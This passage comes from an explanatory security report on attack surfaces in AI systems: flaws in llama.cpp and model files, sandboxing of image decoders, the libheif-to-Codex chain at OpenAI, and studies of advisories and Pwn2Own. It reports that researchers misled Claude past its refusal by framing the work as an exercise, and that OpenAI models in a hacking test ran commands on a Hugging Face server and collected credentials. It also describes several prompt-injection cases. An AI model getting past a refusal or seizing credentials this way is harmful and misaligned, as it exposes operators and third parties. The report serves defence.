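| CVE-2026-43631 and CVE-2026-43632 | Server's idle setting | Requests that arrive as the model unloads | Unpatched on 1 June 2026 |

None of these seven is in the code that reads GGUF headers. So the total of ten is good evidence that llama.cpp has many memory-safety flaws, but weaker evidence about the danger of downloading a model.

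The two flaws in saved sessions are the most similar to the problem with model files. llama.cpp can save its intermediate results to disk and reload them to avoid repeating work. Like model files, these saved files contain sizes that the program has to check. VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b4882–b9058 Buffer Overflow in KV Cache State Restore* gives one of the flaws a score of 9.2, even though the attacker must already be able to write to the server's folder. OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* (2026) scores the other at 6.3 because it only leaks memory, including addresses, into the server's logs.

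Other flaws depend on how an app uses the library. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43627* (2026) describes an overflow in a function that reserves memory, which matters only if the calling program lets outsiders influence the numbers it passes to that function. Debian's *CVE-2026-43622* describes Android sample code that requested memory one way and released it another. Many app developers had copied the sample, so removing it from llama.cpp did not fix their apps. The sample's replacement is only a partial improvement, according to Tokarev and Itach, because the C++ side still doesn't stop one part of an app from releasing memory that another part is using.

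Tokarev and Itach count five of the ten flaws as unpatched in build b9445, which they checked on 1 June 2026, but they name only four. The fifth is probably CVE-2026-43628, because MITRE's *CVE-2026-43628* lists the researchers' own patches as the remedy.

### The maintainers' side

Cyera reported the batch flaw on 13 July 2025, and llama.cpp's maintainers closed the report without a fix on 5 January 2026. That was 176 days later, nearly twice the 90-day minimum that the project's volunteers ask for. The maintainers also closed the Android reports in January, on the day the reports arrived, but they had already replaced the code in question.

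On 11 January the llama.cpp project adopted a change titled "security: narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability". The resulting policy covers the GGUF reader and most of the server. The project requires a working demonstration with every report and refuses reports written entirely by AI. It also advises people to always run untrusted models in an isolated environment, such as a container or virtual machine.

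Such limits are defensible because they leave volunteers more time to work on functions that strangers can reach. The developer of the surrounding program normally supplies the numbers that trigger the batch flaw, and a maintainer could fairly expect that developer to check them.

The server flaws are harder to dismiss. ngxson (2026), who wrote the new policy, argued in the discussion of it that the security programme for the server should concentrate on servers open to public networks. A stranger could exploit the idle setting on such a server. Yet the policy's warning against using the server on untrusted networks would make the same flaws the operator's responsibility. The idle setting was also new, and its flaws entered the code on 21 December 2025, while the batch report from July was still open.

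The public records don't show whether users are now safe. MITRE's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026), last changed on 14 August, lists no fixed build but links to Cyera's patches. CISA's assessment, in the same record, lists no exploitation. In September Debian still listed its llama.cpp package as "undetermined", meaning nobody had established whether the flaw affected it.

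Many people who use llama.cpp can't install a patch themselves because the library is built into another product. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, advises organisations to first find every application that includes it. They can then leave the idle setting off and require a login for any server that outsiders can reach, without waiting for a patch.

### When valid fields don't fit together

A program can check every size in a model file against the file's length and still accept a dangerous model, because the fields may be inconsistent with each other. Keys found recurring mismatches of this kind in a study of software that uses model files, including vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp.

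Developers often compress models by storing weights as small whole numbers and sorting them into groups, each with its own scale factor that converts them back. Suppose a file contains 128 scale factors, numbered 0 to 127, and a separate list that assigns weights to groups. An entry of 500 in that list is an ordinary whole number, and the list may have exactly the declared length, so the mistake appears only when the program looks for scale factor 500.

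That lookup often happens on the graphics processor, long after the loader has finished with the file. Keys traces a real case in GPTQModel, a tool for compressed models, from values in the model file to an out-of-bounds read in GPU code. Keys distinguishes between suspecting such a flaw, showing that a file can reach it, and demonstrating harm. In this case the demonstrated effect was a read, not code execution.

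Safetensors doesn't protect against this type of flaw. Dahlgren and colleagues found that its reader doesn't check the values inside tensors, and Hugging Face chose to document that behaviour. The choice makes sense, because the reader has no information about what a given number is for. The check belongs in the code that uses the list of groups, where the number of scale factors is available. Every program that uses the format therefore needs its own checks, which an audit of the safetensors library doesn't cover.

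### The same mistakes over a network

llama.cpp can share its calculations among several computers. One computer sends tensors to the others through a component called the RPC server (for "remote procedure call"), with a description of each tensor's size and location. The receiving program has to check these descriptions just as it checks a file's header, but here the attacker can send them directly and doesn't have to persuade anyone to download a model.

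Tenable's *CVE-2026-34159* describes a flaw in which the server skipped all its bounds checks when one field was zero. Anyone who could connect to the server could read and write the program's memory and run code. The developers fixed the flaw in b8492. In August 2026, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-78147* reported that the fix had left other fields in the same function unchecked, and that GitHub had automatically closed the report because nobody responded.

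Another flaw became public on 26 November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds write that lets someone without a login crash the RPC server or run code on it. The flaw has a score of 9.3 and affects builds from b11450 until b12658. ThreatRoundup lists no known attacks and no public attack code. The flaw involves tensors with no elements, which Hugging Face had to keep allowing in safetensors. An empty tensor is harmless in a file whose reader checks every access, but it can pass a C++ check that assumes every tensor has elements.

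The first affected build came well after the fix for CVE-2026-34159, so newer code introduced this flaw. llama.cpp's policy already advises against using the RPC server on an untrusted network. Operators who follow that advice are exposed only to attackers already on the internal network.

### Compared with pickles

Moving from pickle to a data format changes what an attacker has to do and how often it will work:

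| | Pickle | GGUF | safetensors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the attacker needs | Someone who loads the file without restrictions | Someone who loads it with a vulnerable build | A flaw in the program that uses the weights |
| Likely result | The attacker's code runs | A crash, and sometimes a leak or running code | An error or crash in the reader, or a memory flaw in later code |
| How reliable it is | Works every time | Depends on the build and the layout of memory | Depends on the program |
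| What the user can do | Refuse pickles or restrict what they may call | Update llama.cpp and isolate it | Update the programs that load the model |

Exploit reliability matters more for a model file than for an uploaded picture. Hacktron's researchers could upload thousands of pictures until one worked. Someone who publishes a hostile GGUF file has to wait for a person to load it, and if the program crashes, that person may delete the model. The publisher also has to guess which build of the program that person uses. An attacker who publishes a pickle doesn't have to guess, because the attack uses a feature that Python provides on purpose.

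Data formats are also easier to inspect. A pickle scanner has to recognise every dangerous function, but a checker for safetensors or GGUF headers can apply a short set of rules to every size and position and reject any file that breaks a rule. These checks wouldn't catch bad values inside a tensor, like the group number in the example above.

llama.cpp's policy recommends comparing a download's hash with a known value. A match shows that nobody altered the file after its publisher made it, which helps with copies of well-known models. It is no help if the publisher is the attacker.

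A cautious user with a choice would pick safetensors over the other two formats. People who run models with llama.cpp or Ollama usually need GGUF, so when they load a stranger's model, their safety depends mostly on using a recent build in an environment that holds nothing an attacker would want.

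## What an attacker gains from a compromised parser

An attacker who takes over a decoder can do whatever the operating system allows the decoder's process to do. The same flaw may therefore expose a company's source code on one server and a single thumbnail on another. Running parsers and strangers' models in an environment that holds nothing valuable limits the damage, even from flaws nobody has found yet.

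In July 2026 three researchers exploited an image decoder flaw by uploading a picture to OpenAI's public forum. That flaw alone compromised only the forum. To reach the company's internal code repository, they also used a flaw in OpenAI's sign-in system and the connections of its coding agent.

### What sits beside a parser

A process normally has all the permissions of the account that started it, and a decoder loaded as a library also shares the memory of the program that called it. On a server that runs a model or an agent, several valuable things may be within its reach:

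| Within reach | Why it is there | What an attacker could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other users' prompts and files | The server handles many people's requests in the same memory | Read private conversations and documents |
| Model weights | The inference server has to load them | Copy the model or change its answers |
| Cloud credentials | Programs need them to use storage and other services | Read or delete the company's stored data |
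| Internal network | The server connects to databases and other machines | Attack systems that the internet can't reach |
| Tokens for an agent's accounts | The agent needs them to use its owner's mail, files or code | Act as the owner |

An attacker can sometimes get sensitive data without running code. Hacktron warns that image-processing flaws can leak other users' data and environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, which often include passwords.

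Credentials are often the most useful thing an attacker finds, because they work on other machines. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, OpenAI's models uploaded a dataset that ran commands on a Hugging Face server during a test of their hacking ability. The models then collected credentials there and reached the production database.

Weights are harder to steal because of their size. Take a model with 70 billion weights of 2 bytes each, on a server that can send 100 MB per second:

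70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB

140 GB / 100 MB per second = 1,400 seconds, or about 23 minutes

If the operator limits outgoing traffic to 1 MB per second, the same theft takes about 39 hours, which gives staff time to notice. An access token is rarely longer than a few thousand characters, so no practical speed limit would stop an attacker from copying it. Hacktron's listed results include users' tokens and cloud access tokens but no model weights.

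### From a picture to OpenAI's code

OpenAI's forum ran on Discourse, and Discourse's developers hosted it. People could log in with their OpenAI accounts through single sign-on, in which the forum sends a visitor to OpenAI's login page and OpenAI confirms who the visitor is. This doesn't require the forum to act as that person anywhere else.

rootxharsh and colleagues suspected that someone who controlled the forum could use this connection to get into other OpenAI services. They had examined Discourse before and considered it a hard target, so they looked for a weakness in the software it depended on. With help from Anthropic's Claude models, they found one in libheif. The complete attack depended on five links:

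| Link | Who controlled it | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| libheif | Its developers | They changed the vulnerable code without marking the change as a security fix |
| Debian's libheif package | Debian | The package lacked the change |
| Image uploads | Discourse | The forum opened HEIC files with the old decoder |
| Sign-in | OpenAI | Whoever controlled the forum could take over its users' ChatGPT and Codex accounts |
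| Codex's connection to GitHub | OpenAI and its employee | Nothing malfunctioned, but the account could reach the internal repository |

Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, explains that the account takeover worked on people who had already logged into the forum and required nothing further from them. The researchers took over the accounts of several employees. One had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's organisation on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The connection included OpenAI's monorepo, a single repository that holds the code for many projects.

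To prove they had access, the researchers used that employee's Codex to open a harmless pull request, which is a proposed change that other developers can review before accepting it. Then they stopped. The main events, in UTC, were:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 23 July | The researchers begin reviewing the forum's image uploads |
| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 | They run code on the forum and gain administrator access |
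| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 | They report the problem to OpenAI |
| 25 July, 13:30–15:30 | They enter an employee's account, open the pull request and stop testing |
| 25 July, 22:49 | OpenAI confirms a fix on its side |
| 27 July | Discourse has a fix ready |
| 28 July | Discourse publishes its advisory |
| 8 August | Debian updates its libheif packages |
| 1 September | OpenAI pays a bounty of $6,500 |

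The researchers reached the internal repository less than 72 hours after they first looked at the uploads. OpenAI confirmed its fix about 14 hours after the initial report and at most nine and a half hours after the researchers entered the employee's account. Debian's update, which Cornelißen dates to 8 August, came two weeks after the break-in and also covered eleven other libheif flaws.

Plumb reports that the researchers did not read OpenAI's source code or test how much further their access extended. The pull request therefore proves that they had access, but not how much they could have copied or whether they could have changed any code in use. rootxharsh and colleagues write that employees could also have connected Slack and email to their accounts, so an attacker might have reached those too.

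The news agency AFP called the work an authorised exercise in a report that ABC Color published as *Investigadores afirman haber hackeado OpenAI con la IA Claude de Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI's statement is narrower. Its bounty programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum, and the company said the payment "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". OpenAI and Hacktron evidently stayed on good terms. According to a notice above Pedhapati's *How an OpenAI Model Hacked Hugging Face*, on Hacktron's website, OpenAI is partnering with Hacktron to find vulnerabilities in its systems.

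### Identity failure or parser failure

Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, mainly blames the sign-in system. A company should expect to lose control of a community forum occasionally, and in Trent's view a login there should never lead to ChatGPT, Codex or GitHub. With the decoder flaw alone, the researchers would have controlled the forum, which would have been serious for its members, but they wouldn't have had access to OpenAI's code.

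The researchers' account supports this reading. According to Cornelißen, they stress that the step from the forum to employees' accounts had nothing to do with Discourse. An attacker could have started from any service that used OpenAI's sign-in. Even if Discourse had fixed its decoder a month earlier, someone who broke into another such service by other means could still have used the sign-in flaw.

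Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* supports the other reading, that this was a parser failure. Its researchers report using the same group of image flaws in attacks on Slack, Meta and GitHub Enterprise, none of which depended on OpenAI's sign-in. They argue that attacks on image decoders bypass the defences developers build into the application. On the forum, for example, the researchers considered Discourse too well built to attack directly and got in through a library it had inherited. They also could not use the sign-in flaw until they controlled a connected service.

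Discourse lost control of the forum because of the decoder, and OpenAI's employees lost their accounts because of the sign-in flaw. A sandbox around the decoder would probably have stopped this attack, but only fixing the sign-in system could protect the accounts from attacks through other connected services. The Hacker News points out that OpenAI has not publicly described the sign-in flaw, so it is unclear how easily an attacker could have found another way in.

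It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for the old decoder, because Discourse hosted the forum and OpenAI couldn't update the library itself. Discourse had got libheif through other software, and Cornelißen notes that a scan of Discourse's own list of dependencies would not have found it. Debian's maintainers had more warning. Cornelißen identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-32882. That flaw and its fix had been public since 19 May, but Debian's packages still lacked the fix when the attack happened two months later. But OpenAI did control its sign-in system and had a say in which accounts could reach its internal code.

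The agent's connections then made a stolen account more valuable. Plumb quotes Erik Avakian, a former chief information security officer for the state of Pennsylvania, who says coding agents can search a large body of code much faster than a human intruder could by hand. An attacker who takes over such an agent gets that ability along with the access. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman warns that AI makes it easier to exploit gaps ranging from bugs buried in software to "forgotten permissions".

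Claude, the researchers' own tool, at first refused to write an exploit for a remote system, so they misled it by presenting their own Discourse site as a hacking exercise, Plumb reports. Nobody had to mislead Codex, which opened the pull request because someone using the employee's account asked it to. That is Codex's intended function, so training it to resist prompt injection would have made no difference.

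This case gives limited support to the people who put conventional flaws first. It is good evidence that ordinary software can expose an AI company, but weak evidence about the decoders inside inference servers, because the picture went to a forum rather than a model. It also doesn't count against the people who put model behaviour first, because the attack didn't use prompt injection and so can't show how dangerous prompt injection is. David C's advice to limit what a misled model can do would have helped here too, since tighter limits on Codex would have restricted whoever controlled the account.

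The case only partly supports the view that the two kinds of risk can't be counted separately. Every flaw in the chain was conventional, so it is easy to classify. But its consequences depended on what an agent could reach, and an image flaw's severity score can't account for whether someone two systems away has connected Codex to GitHub.

### Keeping a hijacked decoder contained

The simplest way to contain a decoder is to run it as a separate process. The operating system gives each process its own memory, so the decoder no longer shares memory with the server's prompts and passwords. But the new process usually runs under the same user account, so it can open the same files and use the same network. It may also inherit the server's environment variables. Process isolation therefore achieves fairly little unless the developer also restricts the process's permissions.

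Linux offers several ways to limit what a compromised parser can reach. Containers rely on namespaces, which give a process its own restricted view of files, other processes and the network. Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), lets a program restrict its own access without administrator privileges. Landlock (2024) explains that a process can only add restrictions, so a hijacked decoder can't remove those the developer set before it opened the file. Availability is no longer much of an obstacle, since Landlock (2025) lists Ubuntu, Debian and Fedora among the systems that support it by default.

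Another way to restrict the decoder is to filter its system calls, which are requests to the kernel to do things such as open a file, send data or start another program. A Linux feature called seccomp can block most of these calls. In its strict mode, described in info-beamer's *Safe file format probing and thumbnail extraction*, a process can do little more than read, write and exit. info-beamer, which makes software for digital signs, uses this mode when processing the pictures and videos its customers upload.

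A decoder in strict mode can't open files or allocate more memory, so before the restrictions begin, another part of the program has to open the image and the decoder has to reserve enough memory. A hijacked decoder can still return a false image or run forever, so the main program has to check its output and stop it after a time limit. Most image libraries need more system calls than strict mode permits, so developers often use a looser filter.

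With containers, Landlock and seccomp, the decoder still shares a kernel with everything else on the machine, and a flaw in that kernel could let an attacker escape. Google's gVisor reduces this risk by putting a second, smaller kernel between the decoder and the real one. This second kernel is written in Go, a memory-safe language. It handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. A small virtual machine, or microVM, gives the decoder its own complete kernel, which the processor's hardware helps isolate from the rest of the machine. Amazon built one such system, Firecracker, to separate customers' programs on its cloud services.

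Google and Amazon have published the code for these systems, so a company doesn't need to design its own. The stronger barriers take more memory or time, which may be a problem for an inference server that unpacks hundreds of video frames for each request, but matters little for a forum that opens an occasional photograph.

A barrier such as a container does little to protect secrets stored inside it from an attacker who is also inside. Codex runs its tasks in managed containers that held GitHub tokens, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026). Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found a command injection flaw, in which a program pastes outside text into a command and the system runs part of that text. TechRadar's *Not just development tools* reports that an attacker could have used the name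 of a code branch to steal the tokens. The attacker would not have needed to break out of the container. OpenAI fixed the flaw with stricter input checks and tighter controls on tokens.

A decoder doesn't need access tokens. An operator can start a worker process with no credentials or network access, give it one file, take back the pixels and shut it down. If the file exploits a memory leak, the leaked memory contains nothing from other users because the worker never handled their files. An attacker who takes over the worker gets no credentials or other users' data, and loses control when the operator shuts it down.

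Workers like these could also make an attack easier to repeat, because a crash no longer takes the whole service down and staff may not notice it. Hacktron's attacks repeatedly crashed image software, but Cornelißen reports that only Shopify noticed, as far as Hacktron knows. An operator who isolates a decoder also needs to count its crashes and investigate when the number rises.

### What Discourse changed

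Refusing unneeded formats takes less work than setting up a sandbox. After a serious ImageMagick flaw in 2016, *ImageMagick CVE-2016–3714*, a post on Discourse's forum, gave administrators instructions for switching off the software's risky features. HEIC is harder to give up because people expect to post photographs from their iPhones, and Discourse added support for it in 2020.

Discourse has since introduced an option that converts HEIC pictures in the user's browser before uploading them. If every honest user's picture arrives converted, the server no longer needs to decode HEIC. But an attacker can skip the conversion and send the original file directly, so the option improves security only if the server also refuses HEIC files. An agent that downloads pictures itself has no user's browser to convert them, so its developers would have to isolate the decoder instead.

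The researchers' timeline doesn't describe the sandbox that Discourse added after the break-in, but the *Safe Image* library shows what one can look like. Saffron and Jarvis (2026) released it in June, a month before the attack. It began as code extracted from Discourse, according to The Ruby Toolbox's *Safe Image*. Whether Discourse used it for the July sandbox isn't public.

The library's documentation, also called *Safe Image*, describes a setup similar to the worker above. Separate helper processes decode the pictures, and Landlock can restrict them. If an administrator turns on Landlock and the machine doesn't support it, the program won't start, so it can't run unprotected by accident. The library also rejects formats the chosen decoder can't handle and, by default, pictures above 128 million pixels.

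Two parts of the library run outside the sandbox. The code that downloads pictures runs separately because it needs network access, which the decoders don't get, and it checks that an address is public before connecting. The library also reads the dimensions of SVG drawings, a text-based format, in the main process, so its developers limit the size and complexity of those files. The library still uses libheif for HEIC files if the system's image software includes it. A new libheif flaw could still compromise a helper, but the attacker would gain far less.

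Microsoft's developers similarly moved FFmpeg into an environment without network access. These examples show that companies can isolate file handling at reasonable cost, but not how many AI services have done so. The containers that run Codex tasks are for executing code, and an outsider can't infer from them where ChatGPT decodes an uploaded photograph or what else is on that machine.

### Why isolation works less well for agents

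A decoder needs one file and somewhere to put the result, so a developer can take away nearly everything else without affecting its work. An agent that answers mail needs the mail. If a hidden instruction misleads it, the agent uses access that its owner deliberately gave it, and the operating system has no reason to intervene. The same measures therefore have very different effects:

| Measure | Effect on a hijacked decoder | Effect on a misled agent |
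| --- | --- | --- |
| No credentials | Leaves little to steal | Stops the harm, but also most of the agent's work |
| No network access | Blocks attacks on other machines and most ways of sending data out | Blocks most leaks, but also browsing and email |
| System-call filter | Blocks most actions outside decoding | Has little effect on tools that work as designed |
| New process for each file | Protects other users' data | Helps little, since one message may be enough |
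| Narrower account permissions | Matters only if the decoder can reach the account | Reduces the harm directly |

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in June 2026. The Hacker News describes it as an optional setting that limits outgoing network requests so that a successful prompt injection is less likely to leak data. The model is still just as easy to mislead, but it can send out less, much like a compromised decoder without network access. The tradeoff is that the setting also disables or limits some useful features.

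Such limits are ordinary software and can have conventional flaws. The security company Check Point found that one malicious prompt could make ChatGPT leak a conversation despite its restrictions on outgoing data, because the Linux environment where it ran code had an overlooked route for sending data out. The attack relied on both the model's behaviour and this flaw in its container. OpenAI fixed the problem in February 2026, and The Hacker News reports no evidence that attackers had used it.

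Another flaw, which Zenity Labs named AgentForger, let an attacker obtain an agent without a prompt injection in a document. An employee who clicked a malicious link would unknowingly create a ChatGPT agent with its approval steps switched off. As in the forum case, the attacker would have gained whatever access the employee's connected accounts allowed. The cause was cross-site request forgery, a familiar web flaw in which a link makes someone's browser send a request they didn't intend. OpenAI had fixed it by 8 June 2026.

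Narrower permissions help against both a stolen account and a misled agent, because the agent has the same access either way. Avakian advises companies assessing a coding agent to start "with the credential" by finding out which account or token the agent uses, what that credential can read and change, and whether it reaches other systems. He also recommends giving agents their own accounts instead of having them use an employee's.

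GitHub supports part of this. Plumb explains that a company can restrict an app to selected repositories, give it read-only access, and issue it tokens that expire after an hour. Short-lived tokens help if someone steals only the token. They would probably have done little in the forum case, because the researchers controlled the account itself and Codex could have obtained a new token whenever it needed one.

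The restrictions also apply to whole repositories. Within a monorepo, GitHub can require a particular team to approve changes to its folder, but it can't hide that folder from an agent that is allowed to read the rest. Avakian suggests keeping code in separate repositories when it needs different levels of protection. That would limit what a hijacked or misled agent could read, but companies use monorepos partly because developers and their agents can work across the whole codebase at once.

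## What advisories, contests and real attacks show

The OpenAI forum case shows how much an attacker could gain from a single decoder flaw, but it was research, and one case can't show how often criminals use such flaws. Advisories, hacking contests and reports of real attacks give broader evidence. Advisories record flaws that somebody found and reported, contests show what skilled people can break when paid to try, and attack reports show what criminals used in attacks that somebody noticed. In 2025 and 2026, most of this evidence concerned injection flaws, missing login checks and misplaced trust in the programs around models, and much less concerned decoders, tokenizers or model loaders.

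### What 295 advisories contain

GitHub keeps a public database of advisories for open-source packages. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched it for advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models, the companies that make them or the tools built around them. They found 295, with these ten weakness types the most common:

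| Weakness | Times listed |
| --- | --- |
| Code injection | 24 |
| Deserialization of untrusted data | 22 |
| Command injection | 22 |
| Operating-system command injection | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting | 19 |
| Path traversal | 18 |
| Slow regular expressions | 14 |
| Allocating resources without a limit | 12 |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption | 11 |
| SQL injection | 11 |

Cross-site scripting lets an attacker place a script in a web page that other people open. The researchers found no new type of programming mistake specific to language models.

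No type of memory-safety flaw is in the top ten, but the sample was unlikely to contain many such flaws. About 87% of the advisories came from the package registries for Python (162) and JavaScript (96), and the rest came from those for Go, PHP, Rust and Java. The study included no registry for C or C++, so a flaw in libheif or llama.cpp would count only if somebody wrote a separate advisory for a package that includes it. MITRE's catalogue also splits memory-safety flaws into several types, including out-of-bounds reads, out-of-bounds writes and use-after-free. The sample contained 99 weakness types, so memory-safety flaws could be fairly common overall without any one type reaching the top ten.

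The keyword search also picked up 35 advisories for packages that have little to do with language models. Shifat and colleagues set these aside and drew 100 at random from the other 260. Two of them independently labelled each advisory using the 2025 edition of OWASP's list of risks, and an advisory could have several labels:

| OWASP category | Advisories out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Supply chain | 44 |
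| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |

Many of the 44 supply chain cases are ordinary bugs in software that other people install, not sabotage. OWASP's supply chain category covers any risk from the models, data, tools and packages that a developer gets from others. The most common weakness among the 44 was operating-system command injection, with nine cases, followed by missing authentication, with six.

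Thirty-seven advisories had more than one label, and the combinations help to explain the figure for prompt injection. Of its 18 cases, 10 also involved improper output handling and 10 also involved excessive agency, with 7 involving both:

10 + 10 − 7 = 13

In at least 13 of the 18, the program either used the model's output without checking it or gave the model too much power. In one advisory, a prompt could influence a tool's settings, which the tool passed to a function that ran commands. Prompt injections of this kind are the most likely to get an advisory, because the program has a defect that someone can report.

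### Older packages and developers' complaints

Memory-safety flaws are much more prominent in a study of older software. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the published code of 52 open-source language models. The code used 482 Python packages, in which the researchers found 890 known flaws. Denial of service was the most common type, with 262 cases, followed by out-of-bounds access with 62 and buffer overflows with 53. The last two are memory errors and together make up about 13% of the total. Of those 115 cases, 108 were in machine learning packages.

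Much of the contrast with the GitHub study comes from TensorFlow, which contains a great deal of C++ and accounted for 200 of the flaws in 2021 alone. TensorFlow, Django (a web framework) and Ansible (a tool for managing servers) together account for 71% of the total. These numbers show that researchers find many memory-safety flaws when they examine a large C++ framework for years. vLLM and llama.cpp don't run on TensorFlow, so the numbers don't measure how many such flaws today's inference servers have.

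Of the 33 models whose code specified package versions, 25 allowed at least one vulnerable version. This is evidence of poor maintenance, but it doesn't mean an attacker could break into all 25, because a program may never call the flawed function.

The study found that half the flaws had been in the packages for more than 56 months before anyone disclosed them, compared with a median of 39 months for Python packages in general. vLLM and llama.cpp are newer, dating from 2023. If their flaws take as long to be disclosed, fewer than half of those in even their earliest code would be public by the end of 2026. Recent advisory counts would then reflect how long people have been looking as much as how safe the code is.

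Nguyen and colleagues studied developers' complaints instead of advisories. In the 753 posts they read closely, they recorded 945 problems with systems and software, 339 with outside tools and services, 164 with models and 77 with data. These counts are weaker evidence that conventional flaws predominate than they first appear. Of the 945 problems, 325 were compatibility problems, such as a crash caused by an unsupported file type, which many security specialists wouldn't count. Another 162 involved memory and resources, a category that includes both buffer overflows and models running out of graphics memory. Problems with prompts and other model input appeared in 7.6% of the posts. That share may understate prompt injection, because developers mostly post about what goes wrong while they build something and may never learn of a successful attack on their users.

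Total counts of flaws vary even more between studies than the types of flaws do. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 6,086 AI-related CVEs, about 20 times as many as the GitHub study. The two used different sources and definitions, so neither total measures how dangerous AI software is. Trend Micro rates 48.9% of the scored flaws as high or critical, but nearly half of the 6,086 have no score, so the severity ratings don't establish the danger either.

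### Pwn2Own Berlin

In the Pwn2Own contest, researchers attack fully updated products live for prize money. The Zero Day Initiative, part of the security company Trend Micro, runs the contest. It reports the flaws to the vendors and gives them 90 days to issue fixes before publishing the details. AI products first became targets at the Berlin contest in May 2025. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) reports that year's results for the organisers, and *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) covers the next year's.

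The table counts every attack that worked on stage, including "collisions", in which a contestant used a flaw that the vendor or the organisers already knew about. It leaves out withdrawn entries.

| Target | Attacks that worked | Kinds of flaw made public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **2025** | | |
| Triton, NVIDIA's inference server | 5 of 7 | Command injection in one attack, a chain of four unnamed flaws in another |
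| Chroma, a database for embeddings | 1 of 1 | None |
| Redis, a database | 1 of 1 | Use-after-free |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors | 1 of 1 | Outsiders could set values that the program trusted |
| **2026** | | |
| OpenAI Codex | 4 of 5 | Unfiltered control characters, outside control of a trusted setting or resource |
| Claude Code and Claude Desktop | 4 of 4 | None, but all four attacks were collisions |
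| Cursor, a coding agent | 2 of 2 | None |
| LiteLLM, a gateway to many models | 3 of 3 | Request forgery, code injection |
| LM Studio, a program for running models locally | 2 of 2 | Request forgery, code injection |
| Ollama | 1 of 1 | None |
| Chroma | 1 of 1 | Integer overflow, race condition |
| Megatron Bridge, NVIDIA's model converter | 4 of 4 | Too broad a list of permitted items, outside input choosing which code to load, path traversal |
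| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | 2 of 3 | Use-after-free |
| Oracle Autonomous AI Database | 0 of 1 | None |

Eight of ten contest attacks worked in 2025, and 23 of 26 worked in 2026. A company can't use these rates to estimate how likely an attack on its own server is to succeed, because teams normally enter only when they think they have a working attack. But the rates show that skilled researchers could break most of the AI products they chose.

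Childs names the kind of flaw for ten of the successful 2026 attacks on AI products. One was a use-after-free, and the attack on Chroma included an integer overflow, which may or may not have corrupted memory. The other eight relied on injection, request forgery, path traversal or trust in the wrong input. On Windows 11, four of the five successful attacks used a memory-safety flaw or an integer overflow. Contestants evidently knew how to exploit such flaws, and they probably used other kinds against AI products because those were easier to find.

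Prize money may also have influenced their choices. The largest award for an AI target in 2026 was $50,000, for the Container Toolkit, while single attacks on Microsoft Exchange and VMware ESXi each earned $200,000. A team that could spend months on a difficult memory exploit therefore had good reason to target something other than an inference server.

Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) offers a different explanation. In it, one of the company's researchers traces the weaknesses in all three coding agents to the powerful developer tools underneath them and to misplaced trust between agents and users. The agents sometimes asked users to accept risks that the users may not have been able to judge. A longer Trend Micro report attributes every successful attack on an AI product to unconditional trust in input from an outside tool or protocol. That explanation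 fits the attacks on LiteLLM and Codex, but it is harder to apply to a use-after-free in the Container Toolkit. The longer report also lists Oracle's database among the products successfully attacked, whereas Childs records the only attempt on it as a failure.

None of the ten AI products attacked in 2026 was an image library or a document parser, so the contest provides no evidence about much of the software that handles an agent's input. It also provides little evidence about prompt injection, because the organisers have not published how the attacks on coding agents worked.

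### The Ollama flaw that missed the contest

One of the 2025 teams, the French security company FuzzingLabs, prepared attacks on Ollama and Triton. *Breaking AI Inference Systems*, by Ventuzelo and Benazzouz, describes the very different results of using a memory-safety flaw and an injection flaw.

The company had already found seven flaws in Ollama between October 2024 and February 2025, including ways to exhaust its memory and steal an access token. It reported them through Huntr, where several reports went unassessed for months. Another company's automated tool later found the token theft flaw too, and that company's report led to the CVE number.

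After the organisers announced the contest's targets, FuzzingLabs looked again and found more memory errors, some of them in llama.cpp. The most promising was a heap overflow that a malicious model file could trigger. Ollama's Go code accepted a field that was too long, and its C++ code copied the field into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length. The team found the flaw four weeks before the contest. Two weeks later, when the exploit was almost working, Ollama's developers removed the flaw in a large rewrite of the code without announcing a security fix.

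Nobody attacked Ollama on stage that year, so the contest results alone give no reason to suspect this flaw. Trend Micro's researcher notes that Ollama's frequent updates make it an unattractive contest target, because an update can waste weeks of work. The updates are less of a problem for real attackers, who can look for people who haven't installed them.

The flaw in Triton was much easier to exploit. The server placed a model's name in an operating-system command without checking it, so someone who could ask the server to load a model could run their own commands. FuzzingLabs' attack worked on the first try, but it counted as a collision because NVIDIA already knew about the flaw. NVIDIA had assigned four engineers to examine its two products before the contest, and they had found more than 20 bugs. The company fixed this one, CVE-2025-23316, which has a severity score of 9.8, in September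 2025.

A criminal choosing between these two flaws would almost certainly pick the one in Triton, because it worked reliably and didn't depend on how memory was arranged. This supports the view that ordinary software exposes AI systems to attack, but it also suggests that memory-safety flaws are not the main way attackers get in while simpler flaws remain.

### Attacks on working systems

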